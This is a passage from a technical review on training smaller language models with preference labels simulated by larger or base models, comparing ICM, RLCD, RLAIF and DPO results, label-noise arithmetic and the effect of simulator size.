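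### Moral judgements

Alizadeh and colleagues then tested ICM on four ethical frameworks. It did best on everyday morality, where it raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model from 67% to 96%. It did worst on utilitarian questions, which ask the model to pick the more pleasant of two situations. Accuracy rose from 49% to 60% for Mistral and from 76% to 82% for Llama 3.1 70B. The utilitarian result is probably the more relevant one, because preference labelling is closer to comparing two outcomes than to judging whether an act is wrong.

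They also tested for social bias, using 8,094 statements that combine 38 human rights with 213 groups of people. Base models answered 12.0% wrongly, chat models 9.9% and ICM 4.1%. ICM has a natural advantage here because the same right appears with every group, so labels that treat all the groups alike are easy to predict from one another. This coherence is desirable, but the result doesn't show that ICM would remove a prejudice that ran consistently through the training text.

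Finally, they used ICM to label 4,000 moral judgements, trained a first reward model on them, and used that model to label the rest of about 199,000 examples. The final reward model was 71.3% to 75.4% accurate, slightly less than one trained on human labels. Yet the policy trained with it won 71.7% of comparisons against the policy trained with the human-supervised reward model. Oddly, the less accurate reward model produced the clearly better policy, so the comparisons may have measured something other than moral accuracy.

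### An assistant trained on its own base model's labels

The largest experiment used Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Thousands of real conversations are too long to fit in one prompt, so Wen and colleagues used a different version of ICM. The base model first labels all the comparisons directly. The developer then splits them into parts, fine-tunes a copy of the model on all the parts but one, and uses that copy to relabel the part left out. After relabeling every part this way, the developer repeats the process. This version has no simulated annealing, so it is closer to the simpler methods of Shrivastava and colleagues than to the original search.

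Wen and colleagues labelled 5,000 comparisons this way, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train an assistant. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with high-quality human labels. The reward model for Claude 4 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, scored the two about equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and coding.

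The reward models themselves were less evenly matched. ICM's version averaged 79% on RewardBench, a standard test, below the one trained on 5,000 human labels. The human labels helped most on difficult chat comparisons and on mathematics, where most of the other reward models scored close to chance. But ICM's version beat a reward model trained on only 512 human labels by 6%. This is a strong reason to try the method if a developer can afford a few hundred human labels but not thousands.

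In this experiment the labels come from the same base model that the policy is trained from, so it shows how useful a base model's labels are, but not how well they transfer to a smaller model. An earlier version used two different models, which Wen and colleagues call an oversight. The older Claude 3 Haiku supplied the labels and the reward model, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was the policy. The resulting assistant won 60% of comparisons against one trained with human labels, so the labels don't have to come from the policy's own base model. But that was a transfer from an older model to a newer one, not from a large model to a small one.

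Other work on transfer provides little evidence. *Unsupervised Model Improvement via Internal Coherence Maximization* (2025), a community article, used labels from the 600-million-parameter Qwen3 to train the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with DPO. Gemma's score on a mathematics test rose from 41.0 to 45.6, but its score on a general chat test fell from 84.4 to 7.0. A fall that large suggests that the model was seriously damaged or the test was faulty. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), which applies a related method to the steps of a solution, suggests using a more capable model to supply the signal for a smaller reward model, but leaves this for later work.

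Although none of these studies tried it, a developer could combine these ideas by having a large base model label a few thousand pairs together, then training a small reward model on those labels to label the rest. The large model would run only on the first batch, which would also limit the compute needed for the search.

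## Training the smaller model on the simulated preferences

Judging, construction and coherence search all produce a file of preference pairs. In the standard procedure, the large model is not used after this point, and the remaining steps run on models about the size of the policy. Yang and colleagues kept these steps the same for every simulator and labelling method they tested, so their settings are a convenient example.

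### From a file of pairs to a tuned policy

1. Choose the starting policy. Many developers begin with supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues started from base LLaMA-7B as it was, so no human demonstrations entered the process.
2. Train a reward model on the pairs. Each task had its own reward model and about 40,000 prompts.
3. Run PPO. At each step the policy writes 512 responses of up to 300 tokens, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy.
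4. Repeat the run with other settings. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the search covered six KL coefficients, doubling from 0.001 to 0.032, and runs of 20, 40, 60 and 80 steps. That makes 24 combinations.
5. Pick one. Each candidate answered 1,000 validation prompts, and the winner was the one whose answers got the highest average score from the reward model that had trained it.

The runs are short, and even 80 steps produce only 40,960 responses, about one for each conversation in the dataset. Too many steps made the policy worse, and on story outlines it declined so early that Yang and colleagues fixed the run length at 20 steps. One symptom was mode collapse, in which a policy gives much the same response to every prompt. Stanford CRFM's *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which introduced the software Yang and colleagues built on, shows the same decline from overtraining with both human and simulated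 preferences.

The KL coefficient determines how heavily training penalizes moving away from the starting model. Suppose training makes each of a response's 100 tokens 1.65 times as probable. The logarithm of the overall ratio is then about 50, so the penalty is 0.05 points with a coefficient of 0.001 and 1.6 points with 0.032. A reward of 1.35 points for an empty "Thank you" would easily exceed the penalty at the lower coefficient, but not at the higher one.

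The right coefficient also depends on the labels, because they set the scale of the scores. A soft label of 0.577, which LLaMA-7B gave in the conversation about ruining a reputation, trains toward a gap of 0.31 points between the two responses' scores. RLCD's labels are binary, so training keeps widening the gap for as long as it runs. A penalty that barely restrains an RLCD policy could therefore almost stop a policy trained on soft labels from changing. It makes sense to search for the coefficient separately for each method, as Yang and colleagues did.

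Step 5 is the weakest part of the procedure. A lower penalty lets the policy reach a higher score whether or not its responses improve, so the search favours the overtrained candidates it should reject. Yang and colleagues accepted this because they assumed no access to a stronger evaluator, but a developer with a large simulator has one if the simulator can judge responses. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the researchers shortlisted four high-scoring checkpoints, had a language model compare the checkpoints' responses with the starting policy's, and read a dozen examples themselves. Comparing 24 candidates with the starting policy on 1,000 prompts would take 24,000 judgements, fewer than labelling the dataset takes.

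The two studies also differ in most of their other settings:

| Setting | RLCD | PaLM 2 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Base LLaMA-7B | PaLM 2 XS after supervised fine-tuning |
| Reward model | LLaMA-7B | PaLM 2 XS |
| Algorithm | PPO | REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO |
| Responses per step | 512 | 128 |
| KL coefficient | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.05 |
| Length of run | 20 to 80 steps | 8 passes through the prompts |

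### What gets through a small reward model

The LLaMA-7B entry is inferred, because Yang and colleagues never explicitly state the size of the reward model for the version with the 30B simulator. It was almost certainly 7B, since they describe the reward model as a fine-tuned copy of the model they started with and say that RLCD leaves the later stages unchanged. They also trained a reward model on human labels, starting from LLaMA-7B, and say that they followed the same procedure as for the reward models in their main experiments.

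Only the reward model's scores reach the policy, so any information LLaMA-30B had about good answers had to pass through a model less than a quarter of its size. If LLaMA-30B prefers a response because the other contains a factual error, and the reward model hasn't learned the fact, the label is no more useful to the reward model than a random one. Suppose half of the preferences depend on tone and half on facts of that kind. The reward model can then match LLaMA-30B on the first half and guess on the rest, for 75% agreement at best. The result may be worse than guessing if the accurate responses happen to be longer, because the reward model can then learn to reward length.

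In the PaLM 2 experiments, the largest model's labels for summaries agreed with people 78.0% of the time, and the small reward model trained on them agreed 74.2% of the time. Agreement fell by about one point for helpfulness and two for harmlessness. These are rough estimates, and the true losses may be smaller, because the labels and reward models were tested on different pairs and the summary labels were tested on an easier set.

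A reward model can also be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. The smallest PaLM 2's labels on summaries were 62.7% accurate, but the reward model trained on them reached 66.4%. Much of the labeller's error came from the order in which it saw the responses, and a reward model scores each response separately, so order can't affect its scores. Small reward models therefore seem to lose some of a bad simulator's mistakes, as well as some of what a good simulator knows.

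How often a reward model agrees with people is an imperfect guide to how useful it is. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a reward model trained on labels from the plainest summary prompt was 77.9% accurate and one trained on labels from the most detailed prompt was 74.2% accurate, but people preferred the policy trained with the second. A developer who compares reward models only on a test set could easily choose the one that produces the less preferred policy.

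The reward model can be larger than the policy because it runs only during training. It takes text as input, so it can also come from a different model family. A 30-billion-parameter reward model would need about 60 gigabytes for its weights at two bytes per parameter, and training it would take considerably more memory. Neither study tried a larger reward model, although doing so would show directly how much the bottleneck hurts performance. DPO doesn't allow a separate, larger reward model, because the policy itself takes the reward model's place.

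### Scoring with the simulator during training

A developer can also remove the reward model altogether. In direct RLAIF, the labelling model reads each response as the policy writes it and rates it from 1 to 10. The score is an average over the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

The average score is then rescaled to between −1 and 1 to give the reward. For example, if the labeller gives a summary a 20% chance of a 6, a 50% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of an 8, the average is 7.1 and the reward is about 0.36.

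This also keeps the preference scores from becoming stale. A reward model usually learns from responses that the policy wrote before training. As training changes the policy, its responses look less like those examples, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. A labeller that was never trained on the policy's early responses doesn't have this problem.

On summaries, human raters preferred the direct RLAIF policy to the supervised starting model 74% of the time. They preferred a policy trained with a reward model, built from the same labeller's preferences, to the starting model 68% of the time. When raters compared the two RLAIF policies with each other, they preferred the direct one 60% of the time. Some of its advantage over the starting model came from longer summaries. The researchers fitted a model that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then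 used it to estimate the win rates at equal lengths. The rates against the starting model fell to 65% and 59%, so the six-point difference between the methods remained.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* attributes the gain to removing the bottleneck and the staleness, but can't separate their effects. The switch from comparing pairs to rating single responses may also have contributed. More importantly, to save compute, the researchers used an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS as the labeller, the same size as the policy. A much larger simulator would have more knowledge for a small reward model to lose, so the gain might be bigger. A base model might also be worse at rating single responses than at choosing between two, and would probably need worked examples to rate them at all.

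The paper doesn't report the running cost of direct RLAIF, but its settings allow an estimate. Eight passes through roughly 117,000 training posts produce about 935,000 summaries to score. Labelling the 92,000 preference pairs in both orders takes 184,000 runs of the labeller, about a fifth as many. At the Ergo price of $1 per million tokens read, and assuming 500 tokens per prompt, the scoring would cost about $470. Each further training run would cost the same, so trying six KL coefficients would cost about $2,800. With a reward model, the developer could reuse one set of labels for all six runs.

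Hardware is the bigger problem when no company hosts the base model. The simulator has to stay in memory for the whole training run instead of only during labelling, and each policy update has to wait for the simulator's scores.

### Who should write the responses

Either the policy or the simulator can write the responses in the preference pairs. If the policy writes them and the simulator judges them, the pairs contain the policy's own mistakes, though they become stale as the policy changes during training. RLCD has the simulator write the responses, which may make them better, but the pairs will not include mistakes that only the policy makes. With LLaMA-7B as the simulator, RLCD's pairs came from the same model as the policy, though with different prompts. When RLCD used LLaMA-30B instead, the reward model was trained on that model's responses and then had to score text from LLaMA-7B.

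PPO partly compensates, because the policy always learns from scores on its own current responses. DPO learns from the pairs directly. Its loss for one pair is:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{better} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{better} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{worse} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{worse} \mid x)}\right)$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the better response by 5 and of the worse one by 25. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the better response is now less than 1% as probable as it was. The lost probability has gone to responses that are not in the data. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* reports that DPO often overfits in this way, sometimes until the probability of the preferred responses approaches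 zero. It proposes distilling a reward model's scores into the policy instead of training on the raw labels.

Evidence from 2025 is less clear that the policy should always write its own pairs. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained three models with DPO. The off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and the on-policy ones came from the model being trained. The same small preference model labelled both sets, so the difference in results can't come from the labeller. The figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions.

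| Policy | Before training | After off-policy pairs | After on-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, supervised fine-tuning only | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2, 2.7B | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

The finished assistant gained three times as much from its own responses as from the dataset's. Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own as from the dataset's, and Phi-2 got worse when trained on its own. Zephyr's own responses were more useful in a second round, after a first round on the dataset's pairs. They took it to 33.3%, compared with 23.8% for a second round on the same kind of data as the first.

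Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing alignment into two stages. A model with little alignment training first needs varied examples, including responses it would not have written. Once it can produce good responses, it learns more from comparisons between its own responses. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports results that fit this explanation. Pairs written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct improved a base Mistral model more than the model's own pairs did, but worked less well for Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, which were already instruction-tuned.

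A small unaligned base model is more like Zephyr or Phi-2 than like Llama 3 8B Instruct, so the evidence favours starting with pairs written by the simulator, followed by a round in which the policy writes and the simulator judges. Some caution is needed because the Qwen model was a finished assistant whose responses scored much higher than Mistral's, and a base simulator's advantage over the policy may be much smaller. The results also concern general quality, whereas in the safety experiments by Wang and colleagues, the policy's own responses gave the lowest attack success rate for all six models.

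*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) got better results from on-policy pairs with every method it compared, but the tuned models tended to be wordier because the reward model that picked the winning responses favoured long ones.

Fresh on-policy pairs also need a judge throughout training, which gets expensive. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which the developer generates one batch of on-policy pairs before training and mixes it with off-policy data. *OffSeeker* (2026) used a single batch to train a research agent. Its policy made several attempts at each task, and the researchers paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gave up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. Using only the best and worst attempts should make the labels more reliable, since a judge is most likely to be wrong about attempts of similar quality.

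A developer can instead repeat the labelling periodically. Interconnects' *Frontier model post-training* counts six rounds of preference data for Llama 3.1, five for Llama 2 and four for NVIDIA's Nemotron. It attributes this mostly to practicality, since annotation companies deliver their data in rounds. A developer using a simulator can choose when to run each round. Six rounds would cost less than $500 at the earlier estimate of about $81 per 40,000 judged pairs, though a self-hosted simulator would have to be loaded again each time.

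*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) gives a reason to keep the evaluator up to date. As a policy improves, its responses to a prompt become more alike in quality. The gain from moving probability from one response to another is the amount moved times the difference in their scores, so moving 10% from a response scored 0.78 to one scored 0.80 gains only 0.002. If the evaluator can't tell the two apart, the policy learns nothing from them.

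The method trains a model to write yes-or-no criteria for each new set of responses and rewards it for criteria that some responses pass and others fail. Criteria that rank every response backwards would separate them just as well, so the method also trains the model on responses whose true ranking is known. With 8-billion-parameter models, this gave better supervision than a fixed 70-billion-parameter reward model, and updated evaluators did better than ones that weren't updated. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore get better results by keeping a small evaluator updated than by using a large, outdated one.

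### How much damage wrong labels do

Every method so far produces some wrong labels, and their effect depends heavily on whether they are random. Let $p$ be the true probability that people prefer one response, and suppose that a share $e$ of the labels flip at random. The preference that appears in the data is:

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 0.9 and 30% of the labels are flipped, $p'$ is 0.63 + 0.03, or 0.66. A reward model fitted to these labels learns a gap between the two scores equal to the log-odds of $p'$, so the flipped labels shrink the gap from 2.20 to 0.66.

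| Labels flipped | Apparent preference | Gap the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.42 | −0.32 |

When fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the better response still gets the higher score, and a lower KL coefficient can make up for much of the reduction in reward scale. When more than half are wrong, the worse response gets the higher score and training makes the policy worse. This is a real risk, since fewer than half of the harmlessness labels were right when the LLaMA models judged without examples.

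Random noise distorts strong preferences more than weak ones. With 30% of the labels flipped, no gap can exceed 0.85, however bad the worse response is. True preferences of 0.99 and 0.9 should give gaps of 4.60 and 2.20, but the noise shrinks them to 0.83 and 0.66. Training then penalizes a reply that almost everyone would find appalling hardly more than one that is merely unhelpful.

More labels can compensate for some of this noise. Flipping a fraction $e$ of the labels multiplies the distance between the apparent preference $p'$ and 50% by $1-2e$, so the number of labels needed to detect a difference grows as $1/(1-2e)^2$. At a flip rate of 30%, a developer needs about six times as many labels, so 40,000 noisy labels are about as informative as 6,400 clean ones. At 40%, the developer needs 25 times as many. Extra labels do not restore the original distance from 50%, but a developer who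 knows the flip rate can recover the true preference as $(p'-e)/(1-2e)$. Estimating the flip rate requires some human judgements.

Measurements of the effect on the tuned policy are harder to interpret. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, reward models trained on AI labels agreed with people less often than those trained on human labels, by about 5 percentage points on summaries, 8 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness. But the resulting policies were as good as those trained with human labels on the first two tasks and better on the third. So a moderate loss of agreement need not harm the policy, particularly when some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human labels.

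In *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training improves when doubtful pairs count for less. They estimated how reliable each response was, for example from the probability the model assigned to it, and multiplied each pair's loss by a weight based on the two estimates. Across three models, three datasets and both PPO and DPO, all 18 weighted versions beat the unweighted ones, by 0.3 to 1.6 points out of 100, as judged by GPT-4o. These gains are small, but unweighted preference training had added only 0.5 to 2.7 points to the supervised models. The experiment shows that weighting helps, but not how much damage a given error rate does, because it didn't flip a known share of labels.

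The errors in simulated labels are also unlikely to be random. Suppose a fifth of the prompts in a dataset are medical questions, and the labels are correct for 40% of those and 77.5% of the rest, or 70% overall. The data looks usable on average, and the reward model will probably learn the non-medical cases well. But on medical questions it will learn to prefer the worse answer, and more data from the same simulator will only strengthen that preference.

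## How the size of the simulator changes the aligned model

A larger simulator usually produces more accurate labels, but the aligned model doesn't always benefit. The labels train a reward model, which then trains the policy, and an improvement can disappear at either step. In the RLCD experiments, LLaMA-30B's labels were more accurate than LLaMA-7B's on every task with both methods. Yet with constructed pairs, the policy trained with the smaller simulator scored better on most measurements.

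### Labels and reward models in the RLCD experiments

Yang and colleagues checked the labels against a reward model that they trained on human preferences and used only for testing. They checked the reward models against human-labelled pairs.

| Pairs and task | Label accuracy, 7B to 30B simulator | Reward model accuracy, 7B to 30B simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Judged, harmlessness | 44% to 46% | 35.6% to 45.7% |
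| Judged, helpfulness | 56% to 66% | 60.6% to 66.2% |
| Constructed, harmlessness | 54% to 60% | 52.4% to 55.9% |
| Constructed, helpfulness | 68% to 74% | 64.4% to 66.7% |

Judged helpfulness labels improved most, by 10 points, and the reward model trained on them improved by 5.6. With constructed pairs, the labels improved by 6 points on each task and the reward models by only 3.5 and 2.3. The two columns use different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that a small reward model can't learn everything a larger simulator has learned. The exception is judged harmlessness, where the reward model improved by 10 points, but only from far below chance to slightly below it.

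### The policies did not follow the labels

Yang and colleagues also used the held-out reward model to score the finished policies, all of which started as LLaMA-7B. The table includes the policy that imitated the simulator's responses to the positive prompts.

| Training data | Harmlessness score, 7B to 30B simulator | Helpfulness score, 7B to 30B simulator |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned LLaMA-7B) | 0.26 | −1.01 |
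| Judged pairs | 1.11 to 0.98 | 0.06 to 0.91 |
| Constructed pairs | 1.43 to 1.28 | 0.98 to 0.80 |
| Imitation | 0.80 to 1.07 | −0.19 to −0.28 |

The larger simulator greatly improved helpfulness with judged pairs, as the labels would suggest. But with constructed pairs, scores fell on both tasks even though the labels were better. The policy trained on constructed pairs from LLaMA-7B scored highest on each task.

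The held-out reward model is itself a tuned LLaMA-7B, so its scores should be checked against other judges. GPT-4 compared 1,000 pairs of responses for each task, and human raters compared 200. The next table shows how the RLCD policies compared with untuned LLaMA-7B. On the human scale, 4.5 is a tie.

| Quality compared | GPT-4's preference for RLCD, 7B to 30B simulator | Human score for RLCD, 7B to 30B simulator |
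|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 82.8% to 78.9% | 5.44 to 5.59 |
| Helpfulness in the harmlessness conversations | 77.0% to 78.3% | 5.30 to 5.45 |
| Helpfulness | 90.7% to 81.3% | 6.52 to 6.42 |
| Story outlines | 76.0% to 55.7% | 6.02 to 5.03 |

GPT-4's preference on helpfulness and outlines fell by far too much to be sampling error. The human scores clearly confirm only the fall on outlines. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2, the standard error on the difference between two of these averages would be about 0.2, so the other three changes in the human scores could easily be chance.

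The paper doesn't compare the two RLCD policies directly. It compares each with the untuned model and with other policies trained using a simulator of the same size. The results against the untuned model still allow an estimate of how often one policy would beat the other, if GPT-4's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. On helpfulness, the policy from the 7B simulator beat untuned LLaMA at odds of 9.75 to 1, and the policy from the 30B simulator beat it at 4.35 to 1. The ratio of these odds is 2.24, so the first policy should beat the second 69% of the time. The same calculation gives 72% on outlines and 56% on harmlessness. Yang and colleagues published their code and simulated preference data, so a team that can tune a 7B model could run the direct comparison.

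The paper doesn't compare the other policies with untuned LLaMA in this way either, but their results against RLCD make it possible to estimate how often GPT-4 would prefer them.

| Training data | Harmlessness, 7B to 30B simulator | Helpfulness, 7B to 30B simulator | Outlines, 7B to 30B simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed pairs (measured) | 83% to 79% | 91% to 81% | 76% to 56% |
| Judged pairs (estimated) | 46% to 71% | 63% to 83% | 46% to 69% |
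| Imitation (estimated) | 68% to 67% | 53% to 59% | 55% to 43% |

Judged pairs barely worked with the 7B simulator but worked well on all three tasks with the 30B one. Even so, on these figures the best policy for each task came from constructed pairs and the 7B simulator. A developer who had only LLaMA-7B would have lost little by not having LLaMA-30B, provided they used constructed pairs.

Longer responses may account for some of the improvement with judged pairs. On the helpfulness prompts, the average response from the policy trained on these pairs grew from 35 tokens to 85, and people and models both tend to favour longer answers. Length can't explain the decline on outlines, because RLCD's outlines grew from 116 tokens to 139 while their ratings fell.

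The larger simulator also made the harmlessness policy's responses less repetitive, which raters in these comparisons can't notice because they see one conversation at a time. The policy trained on LLaMA-7B's constructed pairs often refused in the same words. In a sample of 10,000 words from its responses, only 66.4% of three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 94.7% for untuned LLaMA. With LLaMA-30B as the simulator, the figure was 91.2%.

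### Relabelling the same pairs

The constructed and judged methods differ both in how the simulator writes the responses and in how the responses get their labels. Yang and colleagues separated these differences with a variant called RLCD-Rescore, which keeps the responses to the positive and negative prompts but replaces the automatic labels with the simulator's judgment of each pair. This table shows GPT-4's comparison of policies trained on the two sets of labels.

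| Simulator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 86.0% prefer constructed labels | 86.3% prefer constructed labels | 88.8% prefer constructed labels |
| LLaMA-30B | 54.6% prefer constructed labels | 52.7% prefer judged labels | 63.6% prefer judged labels |

The 7B simulator could generate a good and a bad response but could not reliably identify the better one. At 30B, its own labels were about as useful as the automatic labels on the first two tasks and clearly more useful on outlines.

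The results also suggest that the labels mattered more than the responses. With LLaMA-30B, the relabelled policy beat RLCD 52.7% of the time on helpfulness and 63.6% on outlines. The ordinary judged method, which draws both responses from the same prompt, beat RLCD 52.2% and 64.1% of the time. With LLaMA-30B as the judge, drawing the responses from opposed prompts therefore made almost no difference on these two tasks. The main benefit of the larger simulator seems to be better judgement, which RLCD doesn't use.

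Yang and colleagues suggest mixing the two kinds of label at this size. A simple version would keep only the pairs where both labels agree. If the constructed labels are right 74% of the time, the judged ones 66%, and their errors are independent, the two would agree on 58% of pairs and be right on 85% of those. The real accuracy would probably be lower, because both labels depend on what the same model has learned about helpful answers.

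It is harder to explain why the constructed pairs worked less well at 30B. There are two possible explanations, but neither has been tested. Yang and colleagues remark that phrases chosen for LLaMA-7B may be too strong for a larger model, which would leave the reward model with mostly easy pairs. That is plausible, but if nearly all the pairs were easy, the labels should have been right far more than 60% or 74% of the time. The reward model also learned from LLaMA-30B's writing and then scored LLaMA-7B's, which may have made its scores less useful.

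### Fifteen points of agreement, three points of preference

The PaLM 2 experiments in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* show a similar loss at each step. The policy was always PaLM 2 XS, and the task was summarising Reddit posts.

| Labeller | Labels agreeing with people | Reward model accuracy | Preferred to the starting model | The same, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS (smallest) | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |
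| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| PaLM 2 L (largest) | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |

A 15-point lead in label accuracy shrank to 8 points in the reward model and 3 points in how often people preferred the policy. Adjusting for length removed the remaining 3 points. The lead shrank partly because the reward model did not inherit the smallest labeller's position bias.

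The three-point difference in preference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and it is smaller than the variation between evaluations. People preferred policies trained with the same large labeller and prompt 71% of the time in one evaluation and 67% in another.

That second evaluation compared the plainest and most detailed summary prompts, whose labels agreed with people 76.1% and 78.0% of the time. People preferred the policy trained on the detailed prompt's labels 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. So an extra 1.9 points of agreement appears to have improved the policy more than the extra 15 points from a larger labeller.

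This happened even though the reward model trained on the plain prompt's labels was the more accurate of the two.

This is limited evidence, because the study compares only two policies and reinforcement learning can give noticeably different results from one run to the next. The tests also differ in sensitivity. Against the starting model, the two policies won 63% and 67% of comparisons, which would predict a direct result of about 54%, but the actual result was 59%. Comparisons with a weak common opponent can evidently understate a difference. People never compared the policies from the smallest and largest labellers directly, so the real effect of size could be larger than three points.

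All the PaLM 2 labellers were instruction-tuned. A base model as small as PaLM 2 XS might have been a much worse judge, so using a larger labeller could have helped more.

### Strong results from weak sources

Three studies found that preferences from a weak model did not produce a weak policy, which suggests that the aligned model's quality does not depend mainly on the simulator's capability. However, none of these studies used an unaligned simulator the way Yang and colleagues did.

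*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* starts from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a supervised fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters. The standard preference dataset for this model contains responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o scored those responses at a cost of about $10,000. The study replaced this dataset with responses from two small models, labelling those from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct as better and those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct as worse. DPO on the new data raised the model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 using the original data.

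In a small experiment, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct initially put an average of 5.9 bold section headings in its answers. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. But when it was trained with DPO to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, the average rose to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO had taught it to use more headings, and it went far beyond the number in either example.

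The study also proves a version of this for a simple classifier. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between a model's parameters and the ideal ones, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. When a student learns to prefer one teacher's labels to another's, the useful part of the training signal is:

$$(\alpha_{\text{better}} - \alpha_{\text{worse}})\,(1 - \alpha_{\text{student}}^2)$$

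The formula depends only on the gap between the teachers, not on how good either one is. Teachers with $\alpha$ of 0.6 and 0.4 are right about 70% and 63% of the time. They can still improve a student with $\alpha$ of 0.8, which is right about 80% of the time, as long as their mistakes don't reinforce the student's own. With many parameters, randomly chosen teachers almost always meet that condition. Language models trained on much the same web pages are not random in this sense and may well share mistakes.

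The researchers built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Benchmark scores rose with the difference in ratings between the paired responses until it reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Training on two of the datasets made the policy worse than it was before. In both, the better response came from the 72B model, while the worse one came from the 32B model in one dataset and the 14B model in the other.

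The suggested explanation is that DPO lowered the probability of both responses. When even the "worse" response is much better than anything the policy would write, lowering both discourages good behaviour. A developer who ranks responses by model size should therefore pair a large simulator with a much smaller one, not with the next size down. The problem is less likely with PPO, which trains on the policy's own responses.

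Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, varied the labeller more widely. They trained OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama 3 8B on part of Anthropic's human preference data and had each model label the rest. They also prompted GPT-4 to label the data without this training. Policies based on OPT-1.3B performed about equally well with any of the three trained labellers. OPT-125M's labels sometimes led to a better policy than GPT-4's did.

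OPT-125M's labels matched human ones only 60.6% of the time. The policy trained on them got an average score of 4.84 from a reward model used for evaluation, compared with 2.23 for the untuned model. Training on only the labels that matched human preferences gave 4.78, and training on only the labels that contradicted them still gave 4.01.

Tao and Li's explanation is that the human labels contain many mistakes. When OPT-125M's label differed from the human one, the evaluating reward model agreed with OPT-125M 44.3% of the time. In one such case, someone asked which vegetables are healthiest. The annotator preferred a reply that asked whether they meant benefits or nutrients, while OPT-125M preferred one that recommended kale and broccoli.

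However, the 4.01 figure probably makes wrong labels look less harmful than they are. Before DPO, each policy learned to imitate the responses labelled better, while the untuned model had no such training. Much of the improvement could have come from imitating ordinary assistant replies, regardless of which reply the label favoured.

OPT-125M began as a base model, but it learned what people prefer from thousands of human labels before it labelled anything, so labellers like it were not unaligned in the relevant sense. The result suggests that size matters little once a labeller has had that training. It is much weaker evidence about a base model that has only a prompt to guide it.

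*Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared judges for Gemma 2 9B Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant. Gemma wrote 10,000 prompts and two responses to each, and a judge picked the better response. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with another model as the evaluator.

| Judge | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
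|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.3% | 56.5% |
| Random choice | 8.8% | not reported |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.4% | 58.4% |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct itself | 74.0% | 70.3% |

Gemma's own judgements beat GPT-4o's by 21 points on the raw win rate and by 7 after the length adjustment, so length accounted for most of the difference. GPT-4o-mini, the cheaper and less capable of the two OpenAI models, did slightly better than Gemma on the adjusted figure. Llama 3 8B is almost the same size as Gemma, but its judgements hardly helped. In this experiment, a judge's size and general ability predicted poorly how useful its preferences would be.

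Random labels ruined the model, so the labels still had to contain some information. But the differences between useful judges were small. When Yin and colleagues had the chosen responses rated out of 10, Gemma's picks averaged 9.58, GPT-4o-mini's 9.55 and GPT-4o's 9.52. Every model in this comparison was aligned, so the results don't show that an unaligned 9B model could judge its own responses equally well.

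### Why a more accurate reward model can teach worse

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why a more accurate reward model isn't necessarily more useful for training. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks responses, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. If the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same score, training changes the policy little.

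They measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores given to the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses:

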